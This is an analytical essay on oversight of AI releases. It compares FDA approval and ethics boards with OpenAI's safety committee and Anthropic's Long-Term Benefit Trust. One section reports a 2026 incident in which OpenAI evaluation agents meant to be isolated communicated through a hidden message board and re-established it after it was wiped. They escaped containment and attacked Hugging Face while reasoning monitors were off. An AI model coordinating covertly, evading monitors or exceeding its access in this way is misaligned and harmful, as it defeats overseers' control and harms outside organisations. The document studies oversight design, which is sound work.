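
FDA rejections are fairly common but often temporary. The FDA rejects a drug with a "complete response letter", in which it lists the deficiencies and sometimes suggests how to fix them. The company can then apply again. The rejection rate understates the FDA's influence, because some companies abandon weak drugs when they expect a refusal.

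Drug companies help pay for these reviews through fees required by law, so a company can't stop paying because it dislikes a decision. The industry has a less direct influence when the fees are renewed. Congress renews them every five years after the FDA has consulted industry and other groups, and in return the FDA commits to targets for the speed of its reviews. These targets probably put some pressure on the FDA to decide quickly, but it can still refuse a drug.

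For a long time, the public mostly had to rely on companies to explain why the FDA had rejected their drugs. In 2015, FDA staff published a study in the *BMJ* that compared 61 rejection letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. Often the company had not issued one. Fierce Biotech's *Turns out drugmakers don't tell the whole truth about FDA rejections* reported that in 21% of cases the press release had nothing in common with the letter. The FDA had asked for a new trial in 32 of the letters, but only 59% of the matching press releases mentioned this. In seven letters, the FDA reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one of those companies said so in its press release.

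Companies disclosed even less when the FDA found an application too deficient to review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 such refusals and found that companies had disclosed only 16. The FDA had given 644 reasons for the refusals, mostly scientific deficiencies, and companies had made only 5% of those reasons public. FDA staff wrote both studies and may have wanted to defend the agency's decisions, but anyone who has the letters can easily verify the omissions.

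The FDA began publishing its rejection letters in bulk in July 2025. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*, pointed out that the first batch all concerned drugs the FDA had later approved, and that most of the letters were already public. In September the FDA released 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. It removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information before publishing the letters. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), written by a law firm for drug companies, warns that investors can now compare a company's statements with the FDA's reasons and may sue over the differences.

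The FDA paused the policy in April 2026 after an unnamed drug company petitioned for more say over what the agency discloses, according to Fierce Biotech (2026). The agency released 14 more letters in July and has proposed a rule that would give publication a firmer legal basis. An AI reviewer that published its reasons only because its current leaders chose to could stop just as quickly.

### Research ethics boards

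Researchers submit their study plan, the background evidence and the consent form to a research ethics board (called an institutional review board in the United States). The board judges whether they have kept the risks to participants as low as possible and whether the likely benefits justify the remaining risks. Once a trial is running, the board sees much less information than the monitoring committee.

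The board nevertheless has more formal power. It can demand changes, refuse permission, or withdraw permission later. Under US rules, the hospital or university can block a study that its board has approved, but it can't approve one that the board has refused, even though it usually appoints the board.

Ethics boards seldom refuse a study outright. They usually ask for changes, often to the consent form, and then approve the revised version. A low refusal rate could mean that a board approves almost anything, or that researchers avoid proposing studies they expect it to refuse. Comparing each study's first proposal with the version that went ahead would show more about a board's influence than counting refusals.

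These boards are a poor model for AI in one respect. US rules direct them to protect a study's participants and not to consider the long-range effects of applying its findings. A project to build a dangerous AI system might therefore need no ethics review if it didn't involve human subjects.

Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review to examine the risks that research poses to society. Bernstein, Levi, Magnus and colleagues (2021) describe its first year, when it covered a large AI grant programme at the university. Applicants write a statement about their project's risks and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several fields responds, sometimes over several rounds. The panel's main purpose is to improve projects, but researchers can't receive the grant until they have completed the process.

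In a survey, 58% of the researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to go through it again. The survey was small, so the 58% figure has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The researchers' approval is also weak evidence that the panel is strict, since they might like it less if it often cost them their funding. The scheme works because the university controls money the researchers want. A large AI developer funds its own research, so a similar panel would need some other way to make the developer wait.

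### Whether AI could have an FDA

*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Carpenter and Ezell, examines whether the approval system used for drugs would work for the most advanced AI models. Carpenter, a political scientist, wrote a history of the FDA. They define approval regulation as a minimum standard of experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. The regulator would have little basis for a decision without the experiments, and it could only give advice if it had no licence to grant or refuse.

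They argue that a simple copy of the FDA would fit AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define. A drug company applies to sell a particular substance at a particular dose for a particular condition, whereas an AI developer may release a general model that other companies retrain, connect to software tools and build into their own products. A dangerous ability might appear only in the combined system, for which no single company is responsible.

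Experiments are also harder to design for AI models. The heart trial could count deaths in two similar groups of patients, but nobody can give a dangerous model to half the world and compare the results. Carpenter and Ezell stress that people don't know enough about the possible harms to put reliable probabilities on them, which a reviewer would need to apply a cutoff for approval. The harms could also spread to people who never used the model, whereas a drug mainly endangers the patients who take it.

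A model can also change after approval, when the developer updates it or users modify it. Mistakes may be harder to reverse too. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and retrieved the remaining 234 gallons of a poisonous medicine. Inspectors cannot collect every copy of a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

*Certified Safe* proposes a scheme that would address several of these problems. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model meets each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating how the developer may deploy it and which safeguards must stay in place. The product would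 then be a particular trained model with conditions on its use. Starting oversight before training would also help with the risks of internal deployment.

The scheme is less convincing on experiments, where *Certified Safe* concedes much of Carpenter and Ezell's case. It acknowledges that computing power may be a poor way to decide which models need review, and that developers might secretly use unapproved models internally. It also counts writing a complete list of requirements, and finding reliable experiments to test them, among the major unsolved challenges.

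The FDA's history provides a better reply. Congress gave the agency power over new drugs in 1938, before randomised trials were standard in medicine, and didn't require proof of effectiveness until 1962. The FDA's demands then helped make good trials normal. An AI regulator might similarly start with crude tests and improve them. Carpenter and Ezell also suggest that better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of the difficulties. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether a government should wait for good tests before it creates a power to refuse releases. If the potential harm is large enough, waiting is hard to justify, although a regulator with poor tests will block many safe models.

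Changes after release are probably a smaller obstacle than they appear. Drug companies already file supplements with the FDA when they want to add a use for a drug or change how they make it. An AI regulator could require a new review for major changes and a notice for minor ones. The difficulty would be keeping up, since developers can update a model far more often than a company changes a drug.

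Even a regulator with well-established tests can measure the wrong thing. The FDA had approved encainide and flecainide for serious rhythm disorders, and good evidence showed that they suppressed irregular heartbeats. Doctors then gave the drugs to many other patients before anyone had shown that suppressing those beats saved lives. AI tests have a similar weakness. A model could do well on a test of virology questions without being much help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, or do badly on the test and still be a significant help.

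A review body for AI could copy the FDA's access to evidence more easily than its trials. It could require developers to file their testing plans in advance and hand over the full results, including those from failed and abandoned tests, even while experts still disagreed about which tests were best. It could also use this material to develop better tests.

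## OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board and its Safety and Security Committee

Since October 2025, the Safety and Security Committee, a group of OpenAI directors, has had the formal power to halt the company's releases. Earlier, OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, jointly ran an internal review body called the Deployment Safety Board. Witnesses and journalists have described several occasions when managers bypassed the Deployment Safety Board or misreported its decisions. The committee has more power and is harder to bypass, but outsiders know too little about its work to judge how well it uses that power.

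### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft described the Deployment Safety Board in a document for the British government's AI summit. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* dates the document to 26 October 2023. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up the board's processes in 2021. They had also agreed that a model reaching certain capability thresholds needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. Part of the reviewers' job was to find out what the model could do.

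The Deployment Safety Board had few established tests to rely on. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry". She said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field in The Verge.

Toner was a witness in *Musk v. Altman*, a trial in Oakland, California, that ended in May 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its charitable mission. He sought tens of billions of dollars in damages and wanted to reverse OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company and remove both men, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Safety reviews came up mainly because Musk's lawyers wanted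 to show that Altman couldn't be trusted.

### Three separate allegations

People often merge three stories about the Deployment Safety Board. The first is about a test Microsoft ran without approval, the second is about what Altman told OpenAI's directors, and the third is about whether a particular model needed a review.

The unapproved test took place in India in 2022, when Microsoft tried out GPT-4, then unreleased, in a new version of its search engine, Bing. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress who wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety practices, pointed out that Microsoft at first denied the test and changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified about the test at the trial. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the test was one of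 the warning signs that led OpenAI's directors to fire Altman in November 2023.

The directors complained partly that nobody had told them about a breach in India. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes a New Yorker article in which an employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it.

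In the winter of 2022, Altman reportedly told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives this account, drawing on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey that came out before the trial. The claim therefore rests on Hagey's reporting and deserves less weight than sworn testimony.

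Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave sworn testimony about the dispute over whether a model needed a review. She said in a video deposition that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports her testimony that this was incorrect. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. When a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No".

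The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released it without any safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Murati's reported testimony supports the claim that Altman misdescribed the lawyers' advice, but it doesn't establish that the model was released without a safety review.

Molo put his version of events to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert witness. Schizer said that, assuming Molo's account was accurate, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was right on this point. If most models are safe, most of those that skip review will do no harm, so a harmless outcome is poor evidence that skipping it was reasonable.

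### OpenAI's defence and the verdict

Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and felt bad about what he called misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. When Musk's lawyers read him criticism from several former colleagues, he replied that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. OpenAI argued that Musk was using the lawsuit to damage a competitor of his AI company, xAI.

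Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the newer committee, also testified for OpenAI. He said that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety and that, in his experience, the company had not put profit first. He joined the board of directors in August 2024, so he could say little from experience about the earlier incidents. Some of Musk's own witnesses also helped OpenAI. Under questioning from its lawyers, Campbell agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI had a better approach to safety than xAI.

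On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because the claims were dismissed as too late, neither the jury nor the judge had to decide who was right about the safety reviews.

Even if only Murati's account is accurate, it shows a weakness in the design. Reviewers can block only the models submitted to them, and Altman's alleged statement was about whether this model had to be submitted. People can easily dispute whether a new version of an existing model needs review, since it may be nearly identical to one that reviewers have already approved. If managers decide which versions need review, they can avoid an unwelcome decision without overruling the reviewers. It would be safer for the reviewers to decide which versions need review,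 or for the developer to send them a short notice of every new version and let them choose from those.

### Why the directors couldn't make up for it

OpenAI's directors could in principle have enforced the safety board's decisions, because they had the power to dismiss the chief executive. But they often learned about important events late or by accident. Toner found out about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the whole board had expressed extreme concern about the launch. Zilis has four children with Musk, so her evidence should be treated with caution, but on this point it matches Toner's.

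The detailed evidence the directors did get came from inside the company. Ilya Sutskever, then a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, collected about seventy pages of internal messages to show why Altman and Brockman should not be running the company. According to the New Yorker article, he was so afraid of Altman that he sent the pages as disappearing messages. Employees can reveal what managers leave out, as Schuett and colleagues suggested, but the directors couldn't rely on such disclosures for their oversight.

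The directors fired Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. They had failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go. Murati had raised concerns about him, but she testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she wanted him to return. She also faulted the directors for a process that people couldn't trust. Campbell signed a letter calling for his reinstatement because she feared that the staff would otherwise move to Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

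Dismissing the chief executive was far too drastic a response to one skipped review. The directors might have done better with a smaller power they could use often, such as holding a single release until they saw the safety board's written decision. Staff would have had little reason to threaten to leave over a two-week delay.

### From recommendations to a power to halt

In December 2023, OpenAI published a plan under which executives would decide on releases and the board of directors could reverse their decisions, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). In May 2024, it created the Safety and Security Committee, with Altman in charge. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, noted that Altman had dismantled the company's existing AI safety team a few weeks earlier.

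At first the committee could only make recommendations, and it included Altman, whose decisions it was supposed to examine. He left the committee in September 2024 after a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. Kolter became the chair, and the committee gained the authority to oversee safety evaluations and to delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns, according to Fortune (2024). The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Peters reported in The Verge that company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases.

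OpenAI had given the committee its powers voluntarily and could presumably have taken them back. That changed when OpenAI sought to restructure. It had begun as a nonprofit, so the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, reviewed the plan. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Both attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 in return for a list of commitments.

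| | May 2024 | September 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Sam Altman | Zico Kolter | Zico Kolter |
| Strongest power over a release | Recommend | Delay it until OpenAI addresses safety concerns | Halt it, even if it meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds |
| Basis of the power | OpenAI's own decision | OpenAI's own decision | Commitments to two attorneys general |

### What the 2025 agreements allow

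OpenAI now consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. A public benefit corporation can make profits for its shareholders but has a public mission in its charter. The foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

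The Safety and Security Committee is part of the foundation. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes its powers. The committee can oversee and review how OpenAI and its controlled affiliates handle safety and security when they develop and deploy models. It can also require them to reduce a risk, and it can go as far as stopping a release, even if the model meets the risk thresholds that apply to it.

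The committee's right to go beyond the thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is unusually strong because it lets the committee act on any risk it considers serious enough, including risks the framework leaves out. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter saw the committee's remit as ranging from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health.

This discretion also means that OpenAI can't be sure that meeting its own thresholds will satisfy the committee, so it may face the open-ended demands that are a drawback in Henry and Ottaviani's model. This uncertainty is probably acceptable while the thresholds are as incomplete as they are now, but the committee could reduce it by publishing the reasons for its decisions, so that OpenAI could learn what to expect.

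The agreements also narrow the information gap. The committee's chair must sit on the foundation's board but not on the company's. He can observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything the company regularly shares with its directors, along with any additional safety information it gives them. This access would have helped with the India test only if someone had told the directors about it, since it doesn't reveal problems that managers keep from them.

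Another commitment gives the foundation access to the company's models, research and employees, which could give the committee a more independent view. The committee might be able to commission its own tests or question the engineers who ran the company's tests. That would bring it closer to the FDA, which can redo a drug company's analysis from the patient data. The committee would also need people with the time and skill to do this work.

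The committee's authority covers OpenAI and its controlled affiliates, but Microsoft ran the India test, and OpenAI doesn't control Microsoft. Altman's testimony suggests that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft at least partly closes this gap. He said that Microsoft could commercialise the technology only to the extent that OpenAI did, and that it wouldn't get research OpenAI held back for safety reasons.

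### Halting a release and requesting a delay

Kolter has described the committee's power more modestly than the attorneys general did. Shortly after the agreements, he told the Associated Press that the committee could "request delays" of releases, which sounds closer to advice than to a power to reject.

Both descriptions could be accurate. A committee that can halt a release, like a bank supervisor, may rarely have to order anything. But directors who see their role as making requests may hesitate to give an order when managers resist, and nobody outside OpenAI has seen that happen.

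The best evidence about how the committee works is Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", a figure Field and Lopatto also reported from the courtroom. On many other occasions, he said, the committee's requests for information before its final review had themselves delayed the model. Kolter said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

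He gave no dates and didn't name the models. Both requests could have come before the committee gained its present powers in October 2025, because it already had the authority to delay launches. The length of the delays also matters, because postponing a launch by three days to finish a test is very different from holding it for two months while engineers build a new safeguard.

The lack of resistance is hard to interpret. Managers may have accepted the requests because they knew the committee could halt the release anyway, which would mean the power works well, or because the delays were short and caused little disruption. A better test of the committee's independence would be a case where it held back a model that executives badly wanted to release, for instance in the week of a rival's launch.

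If a request for more data delayed a model, as Kolter's remark about questions implies, OpenAI must have been waiting for the committee to finish its review. Holding the release until then seems to have been the default for those models, which gives the committee some influence even when it never makes a formal request.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known failure at OpenAI since the agreements was the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, compiled a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures, press reports and other sources.

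From 12 May, agents that should have been isolated from one another were communicating through an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a security evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI unintentionally wiped the message board while repairing the server, and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The agents soon found another way to communicate.

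The agents then regained access to the internet and spent a weekend attacking Hugging Face, taking more than 17,000 actions. About 1,200 agents had been communicating, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI had software for monitoring its models' written reasoning but later acknowledged that the software had not run on these evaluations. It announced its involvement on 21 July and afterwards called the incident a potential "warning shot" about losing control of AI. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published a brief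 outside investigation in August.

Agents from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests. A misconfiguration by an outside vendor caused those incidents, whereas OpenAI's agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws in the software meant to contain them. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious of the three, which seems fair given its scale and the coordination between agents.

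OpenAI has said the Safety and Security Committee will oversee its investigation. As of September 2026, the public didn't know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes, or whether the committee had any part in the decisions of 27 June and 7 July.

By 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew that one of their own evaluations was causing suspicious activity, and by 4 July the agents had crashed a server. Both events came before the attack on Hugging Face. An independent person who received a two-page summary on 5 July might well have asked why the evaluations were about to restart.

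It is less clear that the committee could have stopped them. Its authority covers the development of models as well as their deployment, and it can require measures to reduce risk. Pausing a dangerous test would seem to be such a measure, although Delaware's announcement names only halting a release. Timing is the more practical obstacle, because a release gives the committee a natural point to review a model, whereas engineers run evaluations all the time and would have to know which problems to report. The committee could, for example, require notice within a day whenever an agent gains access it isn't supposed to have.

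### What the critics found in September

Not For Private Gain published its timeline in an assessment of how well OpenAI was keeping the 2025 commitments. The campaign is hardly neutral, since it called the restructuring a major loss for the public. Its assessment is still fairly careful, and the campaign credits OpenAI for the two delay requests and for some good appointments at the foundation.

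The campaign rated 20 commitments. It rated five "compliant" and eight "presumed compliant", generally because it had seen no public sign of a breach. Three were "potentially noncompliant", and four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. It rated the committee's power to halt releases as compliant based on Kolter's testimony. That rating is somewhat generous, because his testimony shows that managers agreed to two delays, not that the committee could stop a release against their wishes.

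The presumed group includes the committee's contractual rights, which are central to how it works. The agreements with the attorneys general give the committee a right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, and a contract is supposed to set out that right. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as "safety and security". The campaign also asked for the resolution in which the foundation's directors defined the committee's authority.

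Without these documents, outsiders can't tell whether the committee has to approve every major release or only those that managers classify as a safety matter. They also can't tell whether it has a say in internal tests or large contracts. The campaign asked, for example, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. The argument over GPT-4 Turbo was also about whether a decision needed review, and a narrow definition in the contract would let OpenAI avoid the committee in the same way.

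The campaign found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Everyone on the committee was a part-time director. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give out grants, and in September it still had no chief executive. At the trial, Bret Taylor, the chair of both boards, called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

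The committee may have help that OpenAI hasn't announced. Under another agreement that isn't public, the company must provide the foundation with staff and other resources free of charge. But staff on loan from the company would depend on it for their careers, which would recreate the problem Caputo saw in the Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI's record is a reason to ask for the committee's budget and headcount. In 2023 the company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control very advanced AI. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2%. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for profitable work. It dissolved the team in 2024. Publishing the committee's budget and headcount would make a similar shortfall much easier to notice.

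### Directors with two roles

In September 2026 the foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Three of the four people OpenAI named to the committee in 2024 were therefore directors of the company they were reviewing. One of them, D'Angelo, runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer. By the campaign's count, six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

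The legal conflict is smaller than these figures suggest. The foundation's directors have a duty to its mission, and the company's directors must consider only that mission when they make safety decisions, so a person with both roles should apply the same test in each. Serving on both boards may even help a committee member understand the company's plans and notice when an important detail is missing.

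The conflict is larger in practice, because under any charter directors still know the company's commercial plans when they judge safety questions. They also have to decide whether a question is about safety, which determines whether they may consider the shareholders' interests.

Rosenbacke and colleagues tested independence by asking who can fire the supervisor. If the foundation's board chooses the committee's members, as boards usually do, nine of the ten people who control their positions also run the company, including Altman. The committee is more independent than the Deployment Safety Board was, because managers can't simply replace it, but it is still a board committee and not an independent review body in the sense used here.

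The attorneys general tried to reduce the overlap by requiring a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to appoint one and had not done so by September. The two directors it added in July, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards, and their companies are OpenAI customers. One more independent director would mainly give Kolter an ally, since the other directors would still far outnumber the two of them.

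### Astra and the limits of the thresholds

In August 2026 OpenAI determined that its next major model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of ability in cyberattacks, the highest level in its *Preparedness Framework*. The committee's discretion is useful for this kind of problem. OpenAI paused some of the model's training and testing until it could move the work to more secure systems. Not For Private Gain credits this pause to the company and doesn't mention any involvement by the committee.

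The framework gave little guidance on what to do next. OpenAI had planned to add safeguards for critical models before it built one, but had not updated the document since April 2025. It therefore had to work out its protections for Astra, such as isolated testing environments and network access restrictions, while developing the model. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would update the framework. It restarted its largest training run ten days later and said in September that it planned to release Astra soon.

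Someone had to judge whether the new safeguards were good enough without a written standard. Managers had an interest in the answer, and so did the directors who would benefit from a successful launch. This is a strong argument for leaving the decision to a committee that can look beyond the thresholds and has its own experts. A part-time director with a summary from management would find it very hard to tell whether improvised network restrictions could contain a model that is exceptionally good at breaking them.

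The law doesn't fill this gap. California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million for each violation of its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, but that document omits the older framework's commitment to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level, and it applies largely to models that OpenAI deploys externally. The older framework makes stronger promises but is harder to enforce. The committee could still insist on those promises, since its power to require safeguards doesn't depend on either framework.

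OpenAI had released the model as GPT-6 Astra by early November 2026. The committee's role in that decision matters more than either of the two delays Kolter mentioned, because OpenAI had put the model in its most dangerous category. A short public statement could have listed the evidence the committee saw, any changes it required and whether its members agreed, without describing any security flaws.

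The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards its mission, and the first was due around the end of October. The attorneys general didn't specify that it must cover the committee's decisions. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include them, along with the committee's resources and what it had known about the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public, in 2027 or sooner. The campaign wants it to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive the sale. Public shareholders would have good reason to want to know this too, because a small committee can stop the company's most important product launches.

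## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and Meta's Oversight Board

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outsiders who elect some of the company's directors. Anthropic disclosed a good deal about the Trust in the documents for its public listing, and its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, before OpenAI's. The trustees are further from management than OpenAI's safety committee because they don't sit on the board. They can change who directs Anthropic, but they rarely have a direct say over a release. Meta's Oversight Board is also separate from the company's directors, and it can overrule Meta only on individual posts.

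### How the Trust gets its directors

The Trust has five seats for people with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees have no financial stake in the company. The existing trustees choose new ones after consulting Anthropic, giving management a chance to object. Each trustee serves only one year, which makes it easy to drop a difficult trustee without giving a reason.

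The Trust owns a single "Class T" share, which earns no money and exists only to elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, in which the Trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three.

Anthropic's board now has seven seats. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* explains that the Trust elects three directors and other stockholders elect three, with Anthropic's seven co-founders holding 50.1% of the stockholders' votes. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that person's appointment or removal. The founders will probably control this committee. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, has a seat on it, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

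If the trustees and the founders disagreed, each side could choose three of the seven directors, but neither could replace the seventh alone. Some accounts, such as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), overstate the Trust's power by saying only that it elects four of the seven.

The Trust's majority has also been fragile in practice. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors had become a majority when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Another director, Jay Kreps, left in May. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, then counted three directors from the Trust and three from the stockholders. He could also find only three trustees at that point: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Ben Bernanke,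 a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Kingston noted that they had little expertise in how people might lose control of AI systems. The listing documents refer to five trustees, so the Trust may have appointed more since.

### Who signs off a release

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on releases under the company's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report on its models and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The two officers then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment or development can go ahead. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Trust.

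The trustees therefore usually see the report after the decision. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each release. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the trustees don't have to approve it.

Anthropic's board and the Trust do have a power to reject in one situation. Anthropic might conclude that models like its own are putting the world at high risk, but that its own release would add little risk because competitors are releasing similar models anyway. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Silence doesn't count as approval, so the default favours caution.

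That is a sensible place to put a veto, because a company under commercial pressure will find this argument very tempting. But managers write the report, and presumably they also judge how large a role the argument played. If they rated the overall risk as low, they wouldn't need the trustees' approval. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-4 Turbo exposed the same weakness.

| What the trustees can do | Whose agreement they need | Effect on a release |
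|---|---|---|
| Object during a briefing | Nobody's | None, unless management changes its mind |
| Request an outside review of a Risk Report | Nobody's | Reviewers get 30 days to comment, but the release need not wait |
| Refuse to approve a report that relies heavily on what competitors are doing | Nobody's | Blocks the decision to go ahead |
| Ask the directors to intervene | A majority of the board | Stops the release if the directors order it |
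| Replace directors | Nobody's for three seats, the nominating committee's for a fourth | None until the new board acts |

Trustees with a serious objection to an ordinary release would probably have to go through the directors. They might start with the three they elected, but those directors don't take orders from the Trust. Like the rest of the board, they have to balance Anthropic's mission against its stockholders' financial interests, and they may decide the trustees are wrong. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley quoted by La Nación, says the trustees would then have to remove directors, and might not be able to remove a majority. They also can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

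Replacing directors could easily take longer than the time left before a launch, so the Trust is better suited to correcting a company that keeps making bad decisions than to stopping a single bad decision.

### What the trustees know

Anthropic has improved the trustees' access to information. It says an April 2026 update to the policy entitled them to regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards, and let them request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic later promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which could also help if the evaluators talk to the trustees.

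Most of what the trustees learn still comes from the managers whose decisions they might question. Employees can anonymously report possible breaches of the policy, but the regular summaries of those reports go to the board. Sending the trustees a copy would take little effort and would give them a source independent of the chief executive.

The trustees also have fewer fixed rules to enforce than before. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it replaced this with a more conditional policy, on the grounds that a developer who paused alone might leave the lead to less careful competitors. Anthropic still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained. Its reasons for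 the change may well be right, but trustees must now usually argue that management has misjudged the risk, where before they could point to a missing safeguard.

### Whether stockholders can override the Trust

Under the Trust's original terms, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. Yoshino and Lemos complained in July 2026 that these powers were poorly understood and that the agreement governing the Trust was not public. A trustee who doesn't know how many votes could overrule the Trust, or who would cast them, has a reason to avoid conflict.

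The listing documents shift the concern from outside investors to the founders. The first confidential draft gave the founders no special share, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A later draft added one that carries 50.1% of the votes on every matter put to stockholders. If the founders can't agree, its votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's. Amazon and Google, two of the largest investors, receive shares without ordinary voting rights.

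According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This seriously limits the Trust, which is meant to hold the founders to the company's mission. Anthropic's employees would have votes, and they could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did when Altman was fired.

The founders' control could last for decades. It ends about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). According to the column, it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer devoted to safety and tried to use the trust's board majority against them.

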